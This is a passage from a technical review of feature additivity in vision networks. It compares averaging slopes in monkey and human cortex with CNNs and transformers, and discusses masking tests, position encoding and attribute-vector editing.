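The object-pair design comes from neuroscience. In *Multiple Object Response Normalization in Monkey Inferotemporal Cortex*, Zoccolan, Cox and DiCarlo (2005) recorded from neurons in the monkey inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the brain's object-recognition pathway. They compared each neuron's response to a pair of objects with the sum of its responses to the two objects alone. When the pair response is plotted against this sum, the slope is 1 if responses add and 0.5 if they average. The measured slope was about 0.55. At that slope, a neuron that fires 40 times a second for a cup and 20 times for a shoe would fire about 33 times for both, close to the average of 30 and far below the sum of 60.

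When they pooled neurons, Zoccolan and colleagues found almost perfect averaging. Their preferred explanation is normalisation, a process that divides a neuron's input by the total activity of a group of neurons. In a simplified version, object A gives the neuron an input D_A and raises the group's activity by N_A, and the neuron's response is

R(A) = D_A / (σ + N_A),

where σ is a constant. With both objects present, the inputs add and so do the group activities:

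R(A and B together) = (D_A + D_B) / (σ + N_A + N_B).

If each object produces the same group activity N, the averaging slope is (σ + N) / (σ + 2N). The slope is close to 1 when N is much smaller than σ, and close to 0.5 when N is much larger. A slope of 0.55 means N is 4.5 times σ.

If A excites the group far more than B does, the response to both is close to the response to A alone. *Representation of multiple objects in macaque category-selective areas* (Bao and Tsao, 2018) found such winner-take-all responses in areas that specialise in faces or bodies, where neighbouring neurons prefer the same category. With other combinations of category, position and contrast, responses in the same areas were weighted averages, so equal averaging is not a general rule even in the brain.

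Normalisation breaks additivity because it makes each object weaken the other's effect on the features. In a layer that averaged perfectly, the features of a pair would be the average of f(A) and f(B), so the corrected sum would give twice the actual change from the blank page.

### The baseline in the averaging slope

Tripp (2016), in *Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex*, made the same comparison for AlexNet and VGG-16. Each of the 16 pairs had one of four images above the centre of a grey background and one of four others below it. Tripp recorded responses in the last three layers of each network. Responses to pairs varied more than in monkeys. In all six layers, the mean and the most common response to pairs both fell between the average and the sum of the responses to the single images. Tripp concluded that the networks normalise less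 strongly than the cortex.

However, perfectly additive units can give the same result, because the sum of the single-object responses counts the baseline twice. Suppose a unit responds with 10 to the grey background, and one object adds 4 and the other 6. It then responds with 14 and 16 to the objects alone and 20 to the pair. The unit is perfectly additive, but its response to the pair is only two thirds of 30, the sum of the single-object responses. Whenever the baseline and the combined change from the two objects are both positive, this fraction lies between one half and one, which is where Tripp found most responses. Tripp subtracted a baseline in an experiment on partly hidden shapes but describes no such step for the object pairs.

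The same problem affects a larger test. Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021), in *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, placed 49 grey-scale objects at three locations and combined them at random into 200 pairs and 200 triplets. For each layer of VGG-16, they plotted many units together, comparing the responses to combinations with the summed responses to single objects. They left out units that did not respond to objects at all three locations. For the class scores, the slope was 0.60 for pairs and 0.42 for triplets, where perfect averaging would give 0.50 and 0.33. Over the later layers, the slopes fell almost steadily towards the values from monkey cortex.

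Jacob and colleagues also tested a VGG-16 with random weights, and its slope for pairs was exactly 0.5. They dismissed this result as trivial because the network responded almost identically to every image, with an average correlation of 0.98 between the features of any two images. The responses to A, to B and to both were therefore nearly equal, so the response to both was about half the sum of the other two.

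A trained network can have a milder form of the same problem. Let V be the variance of the baseline across units and C the variance of the total change that two objects make. If the layer adds perfectly and the changes are unrelated to the baselines, the slope for pairs is

(2V + C) / (4V + C).

When the baseline varies far more than the changes do, this is close to 0.5, as in the untrained network. When V and C are equal, it is 0.60. The table compares several cases with the measured slopes. (The formula and the calculated values are simple algebra and not published results.)

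| Case | Slope for pairs | Slope for triplets |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect averaging | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Perfect summing, same baseline in every unit | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Perfect summing, V equal to C | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Normalisation, N equal to 2σ | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| VGG-16 class scores, measured by Jacob and colleagues | 0.60 | 0.42 |

The third row assumes that the changes made by different objects are unrelated, and the fourth assumes that there is no baseline. These two rows agree, and in general, for any ratio of N to σ, some ratio of C to V gives the same slopes for both pairs and triplets. We therefore cannot tell from these slopes whether VGG-16 normalises its responses or adds them to a baseline.

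The researchers could distinguish the two explanations by also recording the response to the empty background and subtracting it from every other response. An additive layer would then have a slope of 1, and an averaging layer a slope of 0.5.

### Transformers and self-supervised networks

Rajesh, Jacob and Arun (2024), in *Brain-like emergent properties in deep networks*, extended the test to 32 networks, including several vision transformers and networks trained by DINO and MoCo, two methods that learn from images without labels. They looked in the layer just before the class scores for 15 properties known from the brain, two of which are averaging for pairs and averaging for triplets. They report finding both kinds of averaging in every network, whatever its architecture, training images or training method.

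That result is weaker than it sounds, because they count a property as present whenever its score is positive. If the score is the slope, as their description suggests, an exactly additive layer, which has a slope of 1, would also count as averaging. The finding then shows only that units which respond more to single objects also tend to respond more to combinations. It does not show that transformers average, or that training without labels makes no difference to additivity.

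### Five networks and the human brain

Mocz, Jeong and colleagues (2023), in *Multiple visual objects are represented differently in the human brain*, examined single units and whole patterns of activity, not only the pooled slope. They reanalysed brain scans of ten people who had viewed shoes, bicycles, guitars and couches. Some blocks of pictures showed one kind of object, either above or below the centre of the screen. Others showed one kind above and another below. The scans measured activity in the lateral occipital cortex, the human counterpart of the monkeys' inferotemporal cortex. Each measurement came from a voxel, a small volume of tissue that contains a great many neurons.

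Mocz and colleagues gave the same pictures to AlexNet, VGG-19, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections modelled on the visual system. They examined three late layers of each network, with the pictures on grey and on white backgrounds. Judging by their layer numbers, they probably recorded AlexNet's fully connected layers before the ReLU, as Lee and colleagues did for the strawberries. The table shows the slopes they report, with the monkey result for comparison.

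| Source of the responses | Averaging slope for pairs |
|---|---|
| Monkey neurons | 0.55 |
| Human voxels, all | 0.561 |
| Human voxels, 75 most reliable per person | 0.573 |
| GoogLeNet, pool4 | 0.529 |
| ResNet-50, class scores | 0.576 |
| AlexNet, fc6 | 0.656 |

In 8 of the 15 layers, including all three GoogLeNet layers, the slope did not differ significantly from the human slope on either background. Whether the difference was significant depended on the background in only 3 layers, and feedback connections had no obvious effect. With only ten participants, though, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that two slopes are equal.

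The comparison may also be unfair because of the baseline. The statistical model of the brain scans had a term for each of the 20 kinds of picture but none for the periods without objects, so the voxel responses were presumably relative to those periods, which would remove most of the baseline. Mocz and colleagues describe no similar correction for the networks. A network slope of 0.57 could then come from units that add, while the same slope in the brain comes from averaging. By the formula above, even AlexNet's fc6 could add perfectly if C is about 1.8 times V.

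A pooled slope can also hide how individual units behave, so Mocz and colleagues fitted a separate slope for each voxel and each unit. About 75% of the voxels had slopes between 0.45 and 0.55, but only 5–35% of the units did, depending on the layer. Most units in these layers therefore do not average, even where the pooled slope is similar to the brain's.

The paper divides units only into those with slopes near 0.5 and those with slopes far from it. The second group could include units that add, units that respond only to the stronger object, and units that respond less to two objects than to one. The paper doesn't report the share of units with slopes near 1, which would be the most useful number for feature arithmetic.

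How to interpret these separate slopes also depends on how the researchers fitted the lines, which they do not specify. If the intercept is free, it absorbs the unit's baseline, and an additive unit has a slope of 1. If the line is forced through the origin, a large baseline pulls the slope towards 0.5. The researchers may have forced the lines through the origin, because the voxels' slopes cluster tightly. Even for the 75 most reliable voxels, the correlation between the two halves of the data averaged only about 0.20, so slopes fitted with a free intercept to 12 pairs each should have been much more scattered.

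### What a high correlation leaves open

Mocz and colleagues also compared response patterns across all the units in a layer. They calculated the Pearson correlation between the pattern for each pair of objects and the average of the patterns for the two objects shown alone. The correlation was above 0.8 in every layer. In the brain, it did not differ significantly from 1 after a correction for measurement noise. Only ResNet-50's last layer matched the brain.

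Correlation, like cosine similarity, ignores scale, so a pair's pattern has the same correlation with the sum f(A) + f(B) as with the average of f(A) and f(B). The high correlations are evidence that the pair's pattern resembles an equal mixture of the two single patterns, whether summed or averaged. Equal mixtures also predicted the pair's pattern better than unequal ones did.

A shared baseline can also raise the correlation by itself. Suppose the pair's pattern and the two single-object patterns all contain the same baseline, but the pair's changes from it are unrelated to the single objects' changes. If the baseline's variance across units is four times that of the pair's changes, and four times that of the sum of the two single-object changes, the correlation is still 0.87. Mocz and colleagues note that high correlations are unsurprising because the same visual features appear in the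 single and paired pictures. As a control, one could correlate each pair's pattern with the average for two objects that are not in the picture.

Even in a layer that adds perfectly, the baseline can lower the correlation between the pair's pattern and the average of the single patterns. Both contain one copy of the baseline, but the pair's pattern contains the full changes and the average contains only half of each. If the changes are unrelated to the baseline, the correlation can fall as low as 0.94, so an additive layer could fail a test that an averaging layer passes. A correlation well below 0.94 would count against additivity too, but a failure to match the brain does not by itself count against it.

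This matters for the paper's main conclusion that objects interact in networks and that a network distorts its representation of one object when another appears. Mocz and colleagues treat objects as independent if the response to a pair is the average of the responses to each object alone, whereas feature arithmetic treats them as independent if the changes they cause add. Under the additive definition, averaging is an interaction, because adding a second object halves the contribution of the first. The paper shows that most network layers differ from the brain, and part of that difference could come from network units being more additive.

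Two further results suggest that the differences are not easy to remove. When Mocz and colleagues kept only the units with slopes near 0.5, the pattern correlation improved in 10 of the 14 layers that had not matched the brain, but only 3 of them then matched it. They also tested versions of ResNet-50 trained on pictures with altered textures, which make a network rely more on shape. One version had slopes closer to the brain's, but the pattern correlations did not improve.

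### Masking parts of a photograph

Brendel and Bethge used the second design to compare their BagNet with ordinary classifiers. Let ℓ(x) be a network's score for one class on photograph x, and let each δᵢ be a separate change to the photograph, such as a mask over one patch. If the parts of the image do not interact,

ℓ(x) − ℓ(x + δ₁ + … + δₙ) = [ℓ(x) − ℓ(x + δ₁)] + … + [ℓ(x) − ℓ(x + δₙ)].

The left side is the drop in the score when all the masks are present, and the right side is the sum of the drops for each mask alone. Both sides measure changes from the same photograph, so the baseline cancels.

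BagNet averages separate scores for small windows of the image, so it satisfies this equation however it is trained, provided the masks are far enough apart that no window reaches two of them. Each mask then changes its own set of windows. If one mask lowers the total score of 100 windows by 30 and another lowers it by 20, the average falls by 0.3 for the first mask, 0.2 for the second and 0.5 for both. Brendel and Bethge point out the odd consequence that five unconnected wheels would give such a model more evidence for a bicycle than an ordinary photograph of one would.

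The argument holds only if the steps after the windows are linear. A non-linear classifier applied to the averaged features could make the equation fail even if no window reached two masks. The probabilities BagNet calculates from its class scores also do not satisfy the equation.

To test other networks, Brendel and Bethge divided each photograph into a grid of square patches and replaced every second patch in every second row with its average colour. This masked about a quarter of the image and left the masks one patch width apart. They measured the drop in the class score with all the masks present and with each mask alone, then calculated the correlation between the drop with all the masks and the sum of the drops with single masks. They repeated this for different patch sizes.

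VGG-16 showed little interaction between parts of the image more than about 30 pixels apart. The network's structure does not guarantee this, because its fully connected layers combine information from the whole image. Deeper and more accurate networks showed more interaction. VGG-16's class scores also had a correlation of 0.88 with those of a BagNet, an additive model, that uses patches of 33 by 33 pixels.

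Brendel and Bethge also masked the 100 small squares that a BagNet rated most important for the class, covering about 13% of the image. After masking, the average probability of the leading class was 0.15 in VGG-16, 0.26 in ResNet-50 and 0.37 in ResNet-152. The deeper networks may make better use of what remains visible, but they may also have been more confident to begin with.

The figure of 30 pixels mixes the effect of distance with the effects of mask size and number, because the masks are always as wide as the gaps between them, and wider masks are fewer. A photograph 224 pixels wide has 196 masks when each is 8 pixels wide, 16 at 28 pixels, and 4 at 56 pixels. Larger masks could therefore show less interaction because they are farther apart, because each one hides more, or because there are fewer of them. Changing only the gaps, while keeping the size and number of masks fixed, would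 isolate distance.

Some evidence from monkeys also suggests that separation matters. Sripati and Olson (2010), in *Responses to Compound Objects in Monkey Inferotemporal Cortex*, questioned the common view that neurons respond only to particular combinations of parts. They noted that this view rested on experiments with parts that touched or lay very close together. Joining two parts can create a new feature at the join, which a neuron may respond to. For separate parts, they concluded that a neuron's response to the whole equals the sum of its responses to the parts.

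Like the pattern correlations, the masking test can miss errors of scale. Suppose that either wheel is enough to identify a bicycle. Masking one wheel might lower the score by 1, while masking both might lower it by 8, four times the sum of the single drops. If that ratio held in every photograph, the correlation would be 1 even though the drops did not add. The slope of the combined drop against the sum would be 4, whereas additivity requires a slope of 1.

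Masking with a uniform square removes content but also adds edges, and the network may respond to them. A masking test on the strawberry pictures would not have this problem, because painting over an object with white gives exactly the page without the object.

Finally, the equation concerns class scores, not whole feature vectors. If the additivity error is 2 in one feature and −2 in another, and a class gives both features the same weight, the errors cancel in its score. Class scores can therefore be close to additive even when the features in the layer below have sizeable additivity errors.

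### Additive components inside image generators

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Primitive Representation Structures for Image Generation*, start from a single generated image and split its feature vector into parts. They take the vector f from an intermediate layer of the generator and write it as

f = f₀ + Δf₁ + … + Δfₘ,

where f₀ is the average feature vector over many inputs. Each component Δf is meant to produce a pattern in one group of image patches and leave the other patches alone.

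To find the components, Chen and colleagues first calculate a minimal feature vector for every set of patches. This is the vector closest to f₀ from which the rest of the generator can still produce those patches almost correctly. Write m(1) for the minimal vector for patch 1, m(2) for patch 2, and m(1,2) for both. With only two patches, their general formula gives three components:

- patch 1 only: m(1,2) − m(2)
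- patch 2 only: m(1,2) − m(1)
- patches 1 and 2 together: m(1) + m(2) − f₀ − m(1,2)

The component for both patches has the same form as the additivity error of two objects, but it uses minimal vectors instead of the features of separate images. It would be zero if the two patches affected the minimal vectors independently.

Chen and colleagues prove that the components add up to f, but this follows from how they define the components and would hold for any network. The component for both patches compensates for any failure of additivity, however large. For example, let one entry of f₀ be 0, and let the same entry be 5 in m(1), 4 in m(2) and 7 in m(1,2). The three components are then 3, 2 and 2, which add up to 7. If the entry in m(1,2) were 100 instead, they would be 96, 95 and −91, which add up to 100.

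They also prove that the sum of f₀ and every component involving patch 1 equals m(1), which follows from the definitions in the same way. They checked such predictions on four image generators, using nine patches from each image, and found errors of 0.3–0.5% of the vectors' length. Because the algebra requires an error of zero, the small remainder presumably comes from approximations in the calculation, and the check provides little evidence about how the generators work.

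The measurements that could have turned out differently are more informative. Chen and colleagues found that most entries of the components were close to zero, so a few large entries account for most of the feature vector. This result pools all the components, so it does not show whether the shared ones are small. The researchers also report experiments in which a component affected mainly its own patches and added a consistent pattern whichever other components were present.

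All the components come from one image, though, so the results do not show that the feature vectors of two different images can be added. They support the idea that a generator builds an image from partly separate contributions, but a classifier might behave differently.

### Where the two designs agree

Researchers have applied both designs to VGG-16's class scores, and the results are compatible. The masking test suggests that distant parts of an image contribute almost independently to the scores. The averaging slope of 0.60 for object pairs suggests that the scores are closer to averages than to sums, but scores that add perfectly to a baseline can also have this slope.

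In both designs, the responses to separate parts predict the pattern of the response to the whole fairly well. All 15 layers in the study by Mocz and colleagues had correlations above 0.8, and VGG-16 showed little interaction between well-separated patches. Both designs rely on correlation for this conclusion, so neither shows that the contributions keep their full strength when they occur together.

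Additivity also seems to weaken with depth in both designs. In the object-pair tests, the slopes move towards averaging in the later layers of VGG-16, and Mocz and colleagues saw a similar trend in every network except GoogLeNet. In the masking test, deeper networks show more interaction than VGG-16. The two tests measure different effects, because the first compares layers within a network and the second compares whole networks. The masking result is firmer, because the trend in the slopes could come from changes in the size of the baseline between layers.

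## How much the features say about position

Additivity tests do not show whether a layer encodes an object's position, because features can add without encoding it. Lee and colleagues measured this separately, using images of single objects. They resized each of their 200 cut-outs to 125 by 125 pixels and to 75 by 75, and placed each version at every possible position on a white 224-by-224-pixel background. This produced 10,000 images for each large cut-out and 22,500 for each small one.

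The researchers passed these images through AlexNet, ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2, a more compact classifier, and through an anti-aliased version of each. They recorded all three fully connected layers of AlexNet and the class scores of the other two networks. The first test was the cosine comparison, with the object in each corner and in the centre as the reference. The second test used linear support vector machines, which separate two groups of feature vectors with a flat boundary placed as far as possible from the nearest vectors on both sides. For each object, the researchers trained one classifier to distinguish left from right and another to distinguish top from bottom. If the features did not change when an object moved, the cosines would all be 1 and the classifiers would be right half the time.

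The table gives the average cosines, with the object in the top left corner as the reference, and the classifiers' average accuracies. AA stands for anti-aliased.

| Network and layer | Cosine, large | Cosine, small | Left–right, large | Left–right, small | Top–bottom, large | Top–bottom, small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet fc6 | 0.830 | 0.754 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.898 | 0.897 |
| AlexNet fc7 | 0.949 | 0.931 | 0.995 | 0.985 | 0.896 | 0.896 |
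| AlexNet fc8 | 0.918 | 0.889 | 0.984 | 0.966 | 0.896 | 0.895 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.945 | 0.921 | 0.992 | 0.980 | 0.889 | 0.893 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.931 | 0.897 | 0.989 | 0.984 | 0.884 | 0.899 |
| AlexNet-AA fc6 | 0.826 | 0.740 | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.898 | 0.900 |
| AlexNet-AA fc7 | 0.947 | 0.927 | 0.988 | 0.977 | 0.899 | 0.899 |
| AlexNet-AA fc8 | 0.930 | 0.898 | 0.976 | 0.959 | 0.899 | 0.898 |
| ResNet-50-AA | 0.948 | 0.909 | 0.990 | 0.980 | 0.893 | 0.897 |
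| MobileNetV2-AA | 0.943 | 0.908 | 0.989 | 0.986 | 0.891 | 0.899 |

### High cosines, readable positions

A classifier can tell left from right using fc7 features 99.5% of the time, although the layer looks almost shift invariant from the cosines alone. The two results are compatible because all the images share a white page, which covers at least 69% of each image.

Suppose a layer has three units, and the white page sets the first to 10. A dog on the left sets the second unit to 1, and a dog on the right sets the third to 1. The feature vectors are then (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1), and their cosine is 100/101, or about 0.99. But the second unit minus the third is 1 for a dog on the left and −1 for a dog on the right, so this difference identifies the dog's position. If we subtract the features of the blank page, (10, 0, 0), from both vectors, their cosine falls to 0.

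The white page isn't the only reason for the high cosines. Small cut-outs leave more white on the page, so if the page alone mattered, their cosines would be higher than those of large cut-outs, but they are lower for every network and layer. Lee and colleagues point out that small cut-outs can move further. A large cut-out moves at most 99 pixels in either direction, which is less than its own width, so any two of its positions overlap.

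The paper also does not report the cosine for different objects in the same place, which makes the value of 0.949 for the same object in different places hard to interpret. If the missing cosine were 0.5, it would suggest that moving an object changes the features much less than replacing it does, whereas 0.95 would suggest that the two changes have about the same effect.

The averages also do not support the claim in the paper's introduction that accurate networks such as ResNet-50 are more fragile under shifts than AlexNet. ResNet-50's class scores have higher average cosines than AlexNet's for both cut-out sizes and all five reference positions. The claim may be about the effects of very small shifts, which these averages obscure.

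### Anti-aliasing

Small shifts matter because convolutional networks shrink their feature maps by keeping only some of the values, such as every second one. For example, keeping the first, third and fifth values of the row (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) gives (0, 1, 0). If the 1 moves one step to the right, keeping the same positions gives (0, 0, 0), so the 1 is lost.

Anti-aliasing, which Richard Zhang proposed for these networks in 2019, blurs the map before discarding values. Lee and colleagues used the Bin-5 filter, which weights five neighbouring values by 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 and divides the total by 16. The kept values in the example are then (1, 6, 1)/16 before the shift and (0, 4, 4)/16 after it, so they still change, but their sum stays at 1/2.

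In the standard networks, the cosine rose and fell in a grid pattern as an object moved across the page. Anti-aliasing removed most or all of this pattern but made little difference over long distances, and the left–right classifiers were still correct at least 95.9% of the time. The grid pattern is also little problem for feature arithmetic, because an object occupies the same pixels in the operand and in the target image.

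### Is vertical position really harder to read?

The classifiers did worse at telling top from bottom, with accuracies between 0.884 and 0.900. This is puzzling because vertical moves change AlexNet's features more than sideways moves do, so they should be easier to detect. Lee and colleagues suggest that a sideways move changes fewer values but changes them more consistently.

They also tested whether training on mirror images caused the difference in the cosines, since it might make a network less sensitive to sideways moves. They trained AlexNet with and without mirror images and found no significant difference between the maps of cosines, so they attributed the bias to the training photographs or the architecture. However, they trained these versions for only 5 passes through the data instead of the usual 90, and an effect could appear with longer training. The architecture is an unlikely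 cause, since AlexNet's filters, steps and pooling windows are the same size horizontally and vertically.

The way the researchers tested the classifiers may explain the gap in accuracy more simply, though this is a conjecture and not a published result. They divided the images into five parts, each with the same proportion of top and bottom images, trained a classifier on four parts, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. This method is called stratified five-fold cross-validation.

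The widely used Python library scikit-learn does not shuffle the data before such a split unless the user asks for it (*Cross-validation*). Without shuffling, the split preserves the order of the data within each class (*sklearn.model_selection.StratifiedKFold*). If Lee and colleagues stored their images row by row and did not shuffle them, each test part would contain one continuous band of positions from the top half and another from the bottom half.

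A large cut-out has 100 possible vertical positions, 50 in each half. Suppose a network's features encode these positions perfectly and evenly, so that a classifier puts its boundary midway between the nearest training positions.

| Test part | Top positions left out | Bottom positions left out | Learned boundary | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–10 | 51–60 | 55.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 11–20 | 61–70 | 50.5 | 1 |
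| 3 | 21–30 | 71–80 | 50.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 31–40 | 81–90 | 50.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 41–50 | 91–100 | 45.5 | 0.75 |

In the first test, the classifier was trained on no objects between positions 50 and 61. It puts the boundary at 55.5, so it misclassifies positions 51 to 55, a quarter of the test images. The same happens with positions 46 to 50 in the last test. The average accuracy across the five tests is 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.12.

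These numbers almost exactly match those of Lee and colleagues, whose average standard deviations for top–bottom classifiers lie between 0.118 and 0.130. The calculation gives the same result for small cut-outs, which have 150 vertical positions. For left–right classifiers, it predicts a perfect score, because each test leaves out 20 complete rows, so the training images still include every horizontal position.

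The large standard deviations are the best evidence that the five parts were not random. Each test used 2,000 images of a large cut-out. If the classifier were right 90% of the time and the images were shuffled, chance would make its accuracy vary by only about 0.007 between tests.

The top–bottom results also hardly vary between networks, layers or cut-out sizes, and none exceeds 0.900, while the left–right results decline from fc6 to fc8. An artificial ceiling at 0.90 explains this difference, but Lee and colleagues' account does not explain why such different networks all reach the same level.

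But the conjecture depends on the order in which the images were stored. If they were stored column by column, the left–right classifiers should have been less accurate than the top–bottom ones. The paper does not state the order, the software used or whether the images were shuffled. The public code or the separate scores for the five tests could settle this. Repeating the analysis with the images stored column by column would also test the conjecture. If the conjecture is right, the gap should move from top–bottom to left–right.

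If the conjecture is right, vertical position can also be read from the features almost perfectly, and the conflict with the cosines disappears. AlexNet may even preserve vertical position better than horizontal position from fc6 to fc8. For small cut-outs, left–right accuracy falls from 0.997 to 0.966 between these layers, while top–bottom accuracy falls only from 0.897 to 0.895.

Shuffling the images would remove the ceiling, but nearly every test image would then be a training image shifted by one pixel. According to scikit-learn's documentation, such artificial similarity inflates scores.

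A harder test would train a classifier on some objects and test it on others. Lee and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each cut-out, so their results show that a classifier trained on a dog can read that dog's position, but not that it would also work for a banana. If it did, the features would encode position similarly for different objects, which would be a stronger finding than that position can be read for each object separately.

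### Failed arithmetic without lost position

The left–right classifiers made few mistakes at fc8, where the strawberry arithmetic failed most clearly, even though many of the images are difficult because the object crosses the middle of the page one pixel at a time. The error rate was 1.6% for large cut-outs, equivalent to fewer than two of their 100 horizontal positions, and 3.4% for small ones, equivalent to about five of 150. If the mistakes cluster around the middle, the features can be used to locate the object there to within a few pixels, so the failed arithmetic need not mean that position information is missing from fc8.

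However, each picture given to the classifiers contained only one object, while the strawberry pictures contained up to three. A layer could record the precise position of a single object but only the average position of several. Such a layer would pass the left–right test but could not distinguish many arrangements of three strawberries.

Linear classifiers could also test the sums directly. One could train a classifier for each corner, using real pictures with various numbers of strawberries, to recognise whether that corner contains one. Applying these classifiers to f(A) + f(B) − f(blank) would show whether the sum has the right layout without using a decoder, which might add or remove a strawberry. One would also apply them to the features of the target image for comparison.

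### How convolutional layers can record position

AlexNet's fully connected layers can record position because they have separate weights for each location. ResNet-50 has no such weights, but its class scores also reveal which side an object is on.

Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, found a surprising amount of information about absolute position in commonly used networks. It is surprising because a convolutional filter applies the same weights everywhere, so one might expect it to detect a pattern but not its location. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Position, Padding and Predictions*, identified zero padding as the main source of this information and found that the networks did not encode position without padding. Zero padding surrounds a map with zeros so that filters can also be centred on the cells at its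 edge.

A row of five white cells, each with the value 1, shows how padding marks the edges. A filter that adds each cell to its two neighbours gives (2, 3, 3, 3, 2), because padding puts a zero beside each outer cell. Applying the filter again gives (5, 8, 9, 8, 5). Each layer spreads the effect one cell further inward, so the middle cell now differs from its neighbours too. Without padding, the filter fits only at the three inner cells and gives a uniform (3, 3, 3).

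The effect matters for the strawberry pages because white enters these networks as positive numbers, which makes a border of zeros resemble a grey frame around the page. The blank page has the same frame, so the frame's own contribution is part of the baseline.

Position information can survive averaging over a whole map. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye: Position Information is Encoded Channel-Wise in CNNs* (2021) attributes this to differences between maps, also called channels. For example, if a filter subtracts the left neighbour from each cell in a row of five white cells with value 1, the result is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), since only the first cell has padding, with value 0, on its left. A second filter that adds the left neighbour to each cell of this result gives (1, 1, 0, 0, 0), a map that marks the left side of the page.

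Now suppose another map has the value 1 wherever there is a strawberry and 0 elsewhere. A unit at each cell adds the two maps, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU. A strawberry in the second cell gives 1, and one in the fourth cell gives 0. The averages over the row are 1/5 and 0, so the average distinguishes left from right. The average is also exactly additive, since the blank page gives 0 and strawberries in both cells give 1/5, the sum of their separate values. Features averaged over all locations can therefore be additive and still record position.

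A network need not use position in this way, and Islam and colleagues found in 2021 that position information could help or hurt performance, depending on the task. Training also affects how networks use position. Liu and He (2026), in *数据增强下深度卷积网络不变性机理的可解释性研究*, examined how data augmentation makes convolutional networks invariant. With shifted images of circles and squares, they obtained a translation invariance score of 0.99 in the second fully connected layer, 45% higher than in the fifth convolutional layer.

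A network can tell circles from squares without information about position, but in real photographs an object's position can be a clue to what it is. So the result need not conflict with the finding that position can be read from the features of networks trained on ImageNet. If the score measures similarity between feature vectors, it has the same weakness as the cosines.

### Position in vision transformers

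A standard vision transformer gets position information from a vector added to each patch's token, not from zero padding. Without these vectors, attention would treat the patches as an unordered set. Moving a strawberry by exactly one patch width across a white page would then only reorder the patches, so the average of the final tokens would stay the same. A move of half a patch width could still change the average, because it changes what each patch contains.

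With position vectors, the average can change even when the strawberry moves by a whole patch. How much it changes depends on the trained weights, and the left–right classifier would be a simple test of whether the position can still be read from the average. If one keeps all the tokens in order instead of averaging them, the features can also record position through that order, as a convolutional map does through its grid.

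## Adding attributes and concepts instead of objects

The strawberry sums combined the features of whole pictures, so each picture contributed its page and everything else in it along with the object. To add a smile to a face, researchers usually instead average the features of many smiling faces, subtract the average for many faces without a smile, and add the difference to the features of the face they want to change.

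The subtraction removes most of what has nothing to do with smiling. Whatever all the faces share, including the baseline, appears in both averages and cancels exactly. Hair, lighting and background vary between photographs, so they cancel only approximately. If these variations have length σ in a single feature vector and are independent between photographs, the difference between two averages over K photographs each contains a random remainder of length σ√(2/K), which is 14% of σ when K is 100. (This follows from ordinary statistics, not a published result.) Averaging doesn't shrink a consistent difference between the two sets, so if the smiling people are also younger, the vector will add youth along with the smile.

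### Deep Feature Interpolation

Upchurch, Gardner and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Feature Interpolation for Image Content Changes*, built an image editor on this idea. It uses VGG-19 as trained on ImageNet and needs no further training. To give a man a moustache, the method takes four steps:

1. It selects K photographs of men with moustaches and K of men without, all as similar as possible to the man in question. Similarity means the number of matching labels, such as age and hair colour, or the cosine between features if there are no labels.
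2. It averages the features in each set and subtracts one average from the other, which gives the attribute vector w.
3. It adds a multiple of this vector to the man's own features, giving f(x) + αw.
4. It searches for an image z whose features match the result, much as Mahendran and Vedaldi did, by minimising ½‖f(x) + αw − f(z)‖² + λR(z), where R is a smoothness penalty like theirs.

The feature vector combines three convolutional layers that preserve spatial position, so the faces must be aligned. Suppose one cell of a feature map has the value 10 whenever a moustache lies beneath the nose. If the faces are aligned, w contains 10 in that cell. If the moustaches are spread evenly over 25 cells, w contains 0.4 in each, and adding w would smear a faint moustache over the whole face. The method therefore removes the position of incidental content but relies on the attribute staying in one place.

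Upchurch and colleagues compared their method, Deep Feature Interpolation, with AEGAN, a generative model that also edits faces by vector arithmetic. For 38 photographs and six attributes, they asked 136 online workers which of two edited pictures better showed the attribute while preserving the person's identity. The workers preferred Deep Feature Interpolation by 12 to 1 overall, with ratios ranging from 4.6 to 1 for making a face older to 38 to 1 for adding glasses.

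This shows that the editor was useful, but it is weaker evidence about additivity. AEGAN has to redraw the whole face from a compressed code and may lose the person's identity before any arithmetic takes place, whereas Deep Feature Interpolation starts from detailed features of the original photograph. The workers were also not offered the unedited photograph, so a picture that had barely changed could have won just by preserving the person's identity. A stricter test would be to photograph the same man with and without glasses and compare the difference between the two photographs' features with w.

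The method cannot rotate an object or change its shape. Upchurch and colleagues also used it to fill in missing parts of pictures, with the difference between complete and masked photographs as the attribute vector. It worked well when the centre of a face was missing, but a specialised generative model did better when half the image was missing. Averaging too many neighbours once produced a nose with two tips, because some of the faces were turned left and others right.

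### Latent inputs and class averages

Radford and colleagues also used averages in their arithmetic, but of a generator's inputs. *Generative Adversarial Networks and Adversarial Autoencoders* (2021) describes their best-known example, in which they took the average input for a man with glasses, subtracted the average for a man without glasses, and added the average for a woman without glasses. From the result, the generator produced a woman with glasses. These inputs are not features extracted from photographs, so the example is only weak evidence about a classifier's features.

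Garcia-Gasulla, Ayguadé and colleagues (2015), in *Extracting Visual Patterns from Deep Learning Representations*, tried arithmetic on averaged activations from GoogLeNet, a trained classifier. They recorded more than a million activations for each of 20,000 photographs and averaged them within each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes to get one vector per class, using 11 to 32 photographs for each. They subtracted one class vector from another, set negative entries to zero, and looked for the class whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to the result.

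| Subtraction | Closest class |
|---|---|
| Church − mosque | Bell cote (a shelter for church bells) |
| Mosque − church | Stupa (a domed Buddhist monument) |
| Horse cart − horse | Rickshaw |
| Polar bear − brown bear | Kuvasz (a white dog) |
| Giant panda − brown bear | Skunk |

These answers are appealing, but the paper gives only five and no success rate. They are also open to an old criticism of word analogies.

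### The nearest neighbour problem

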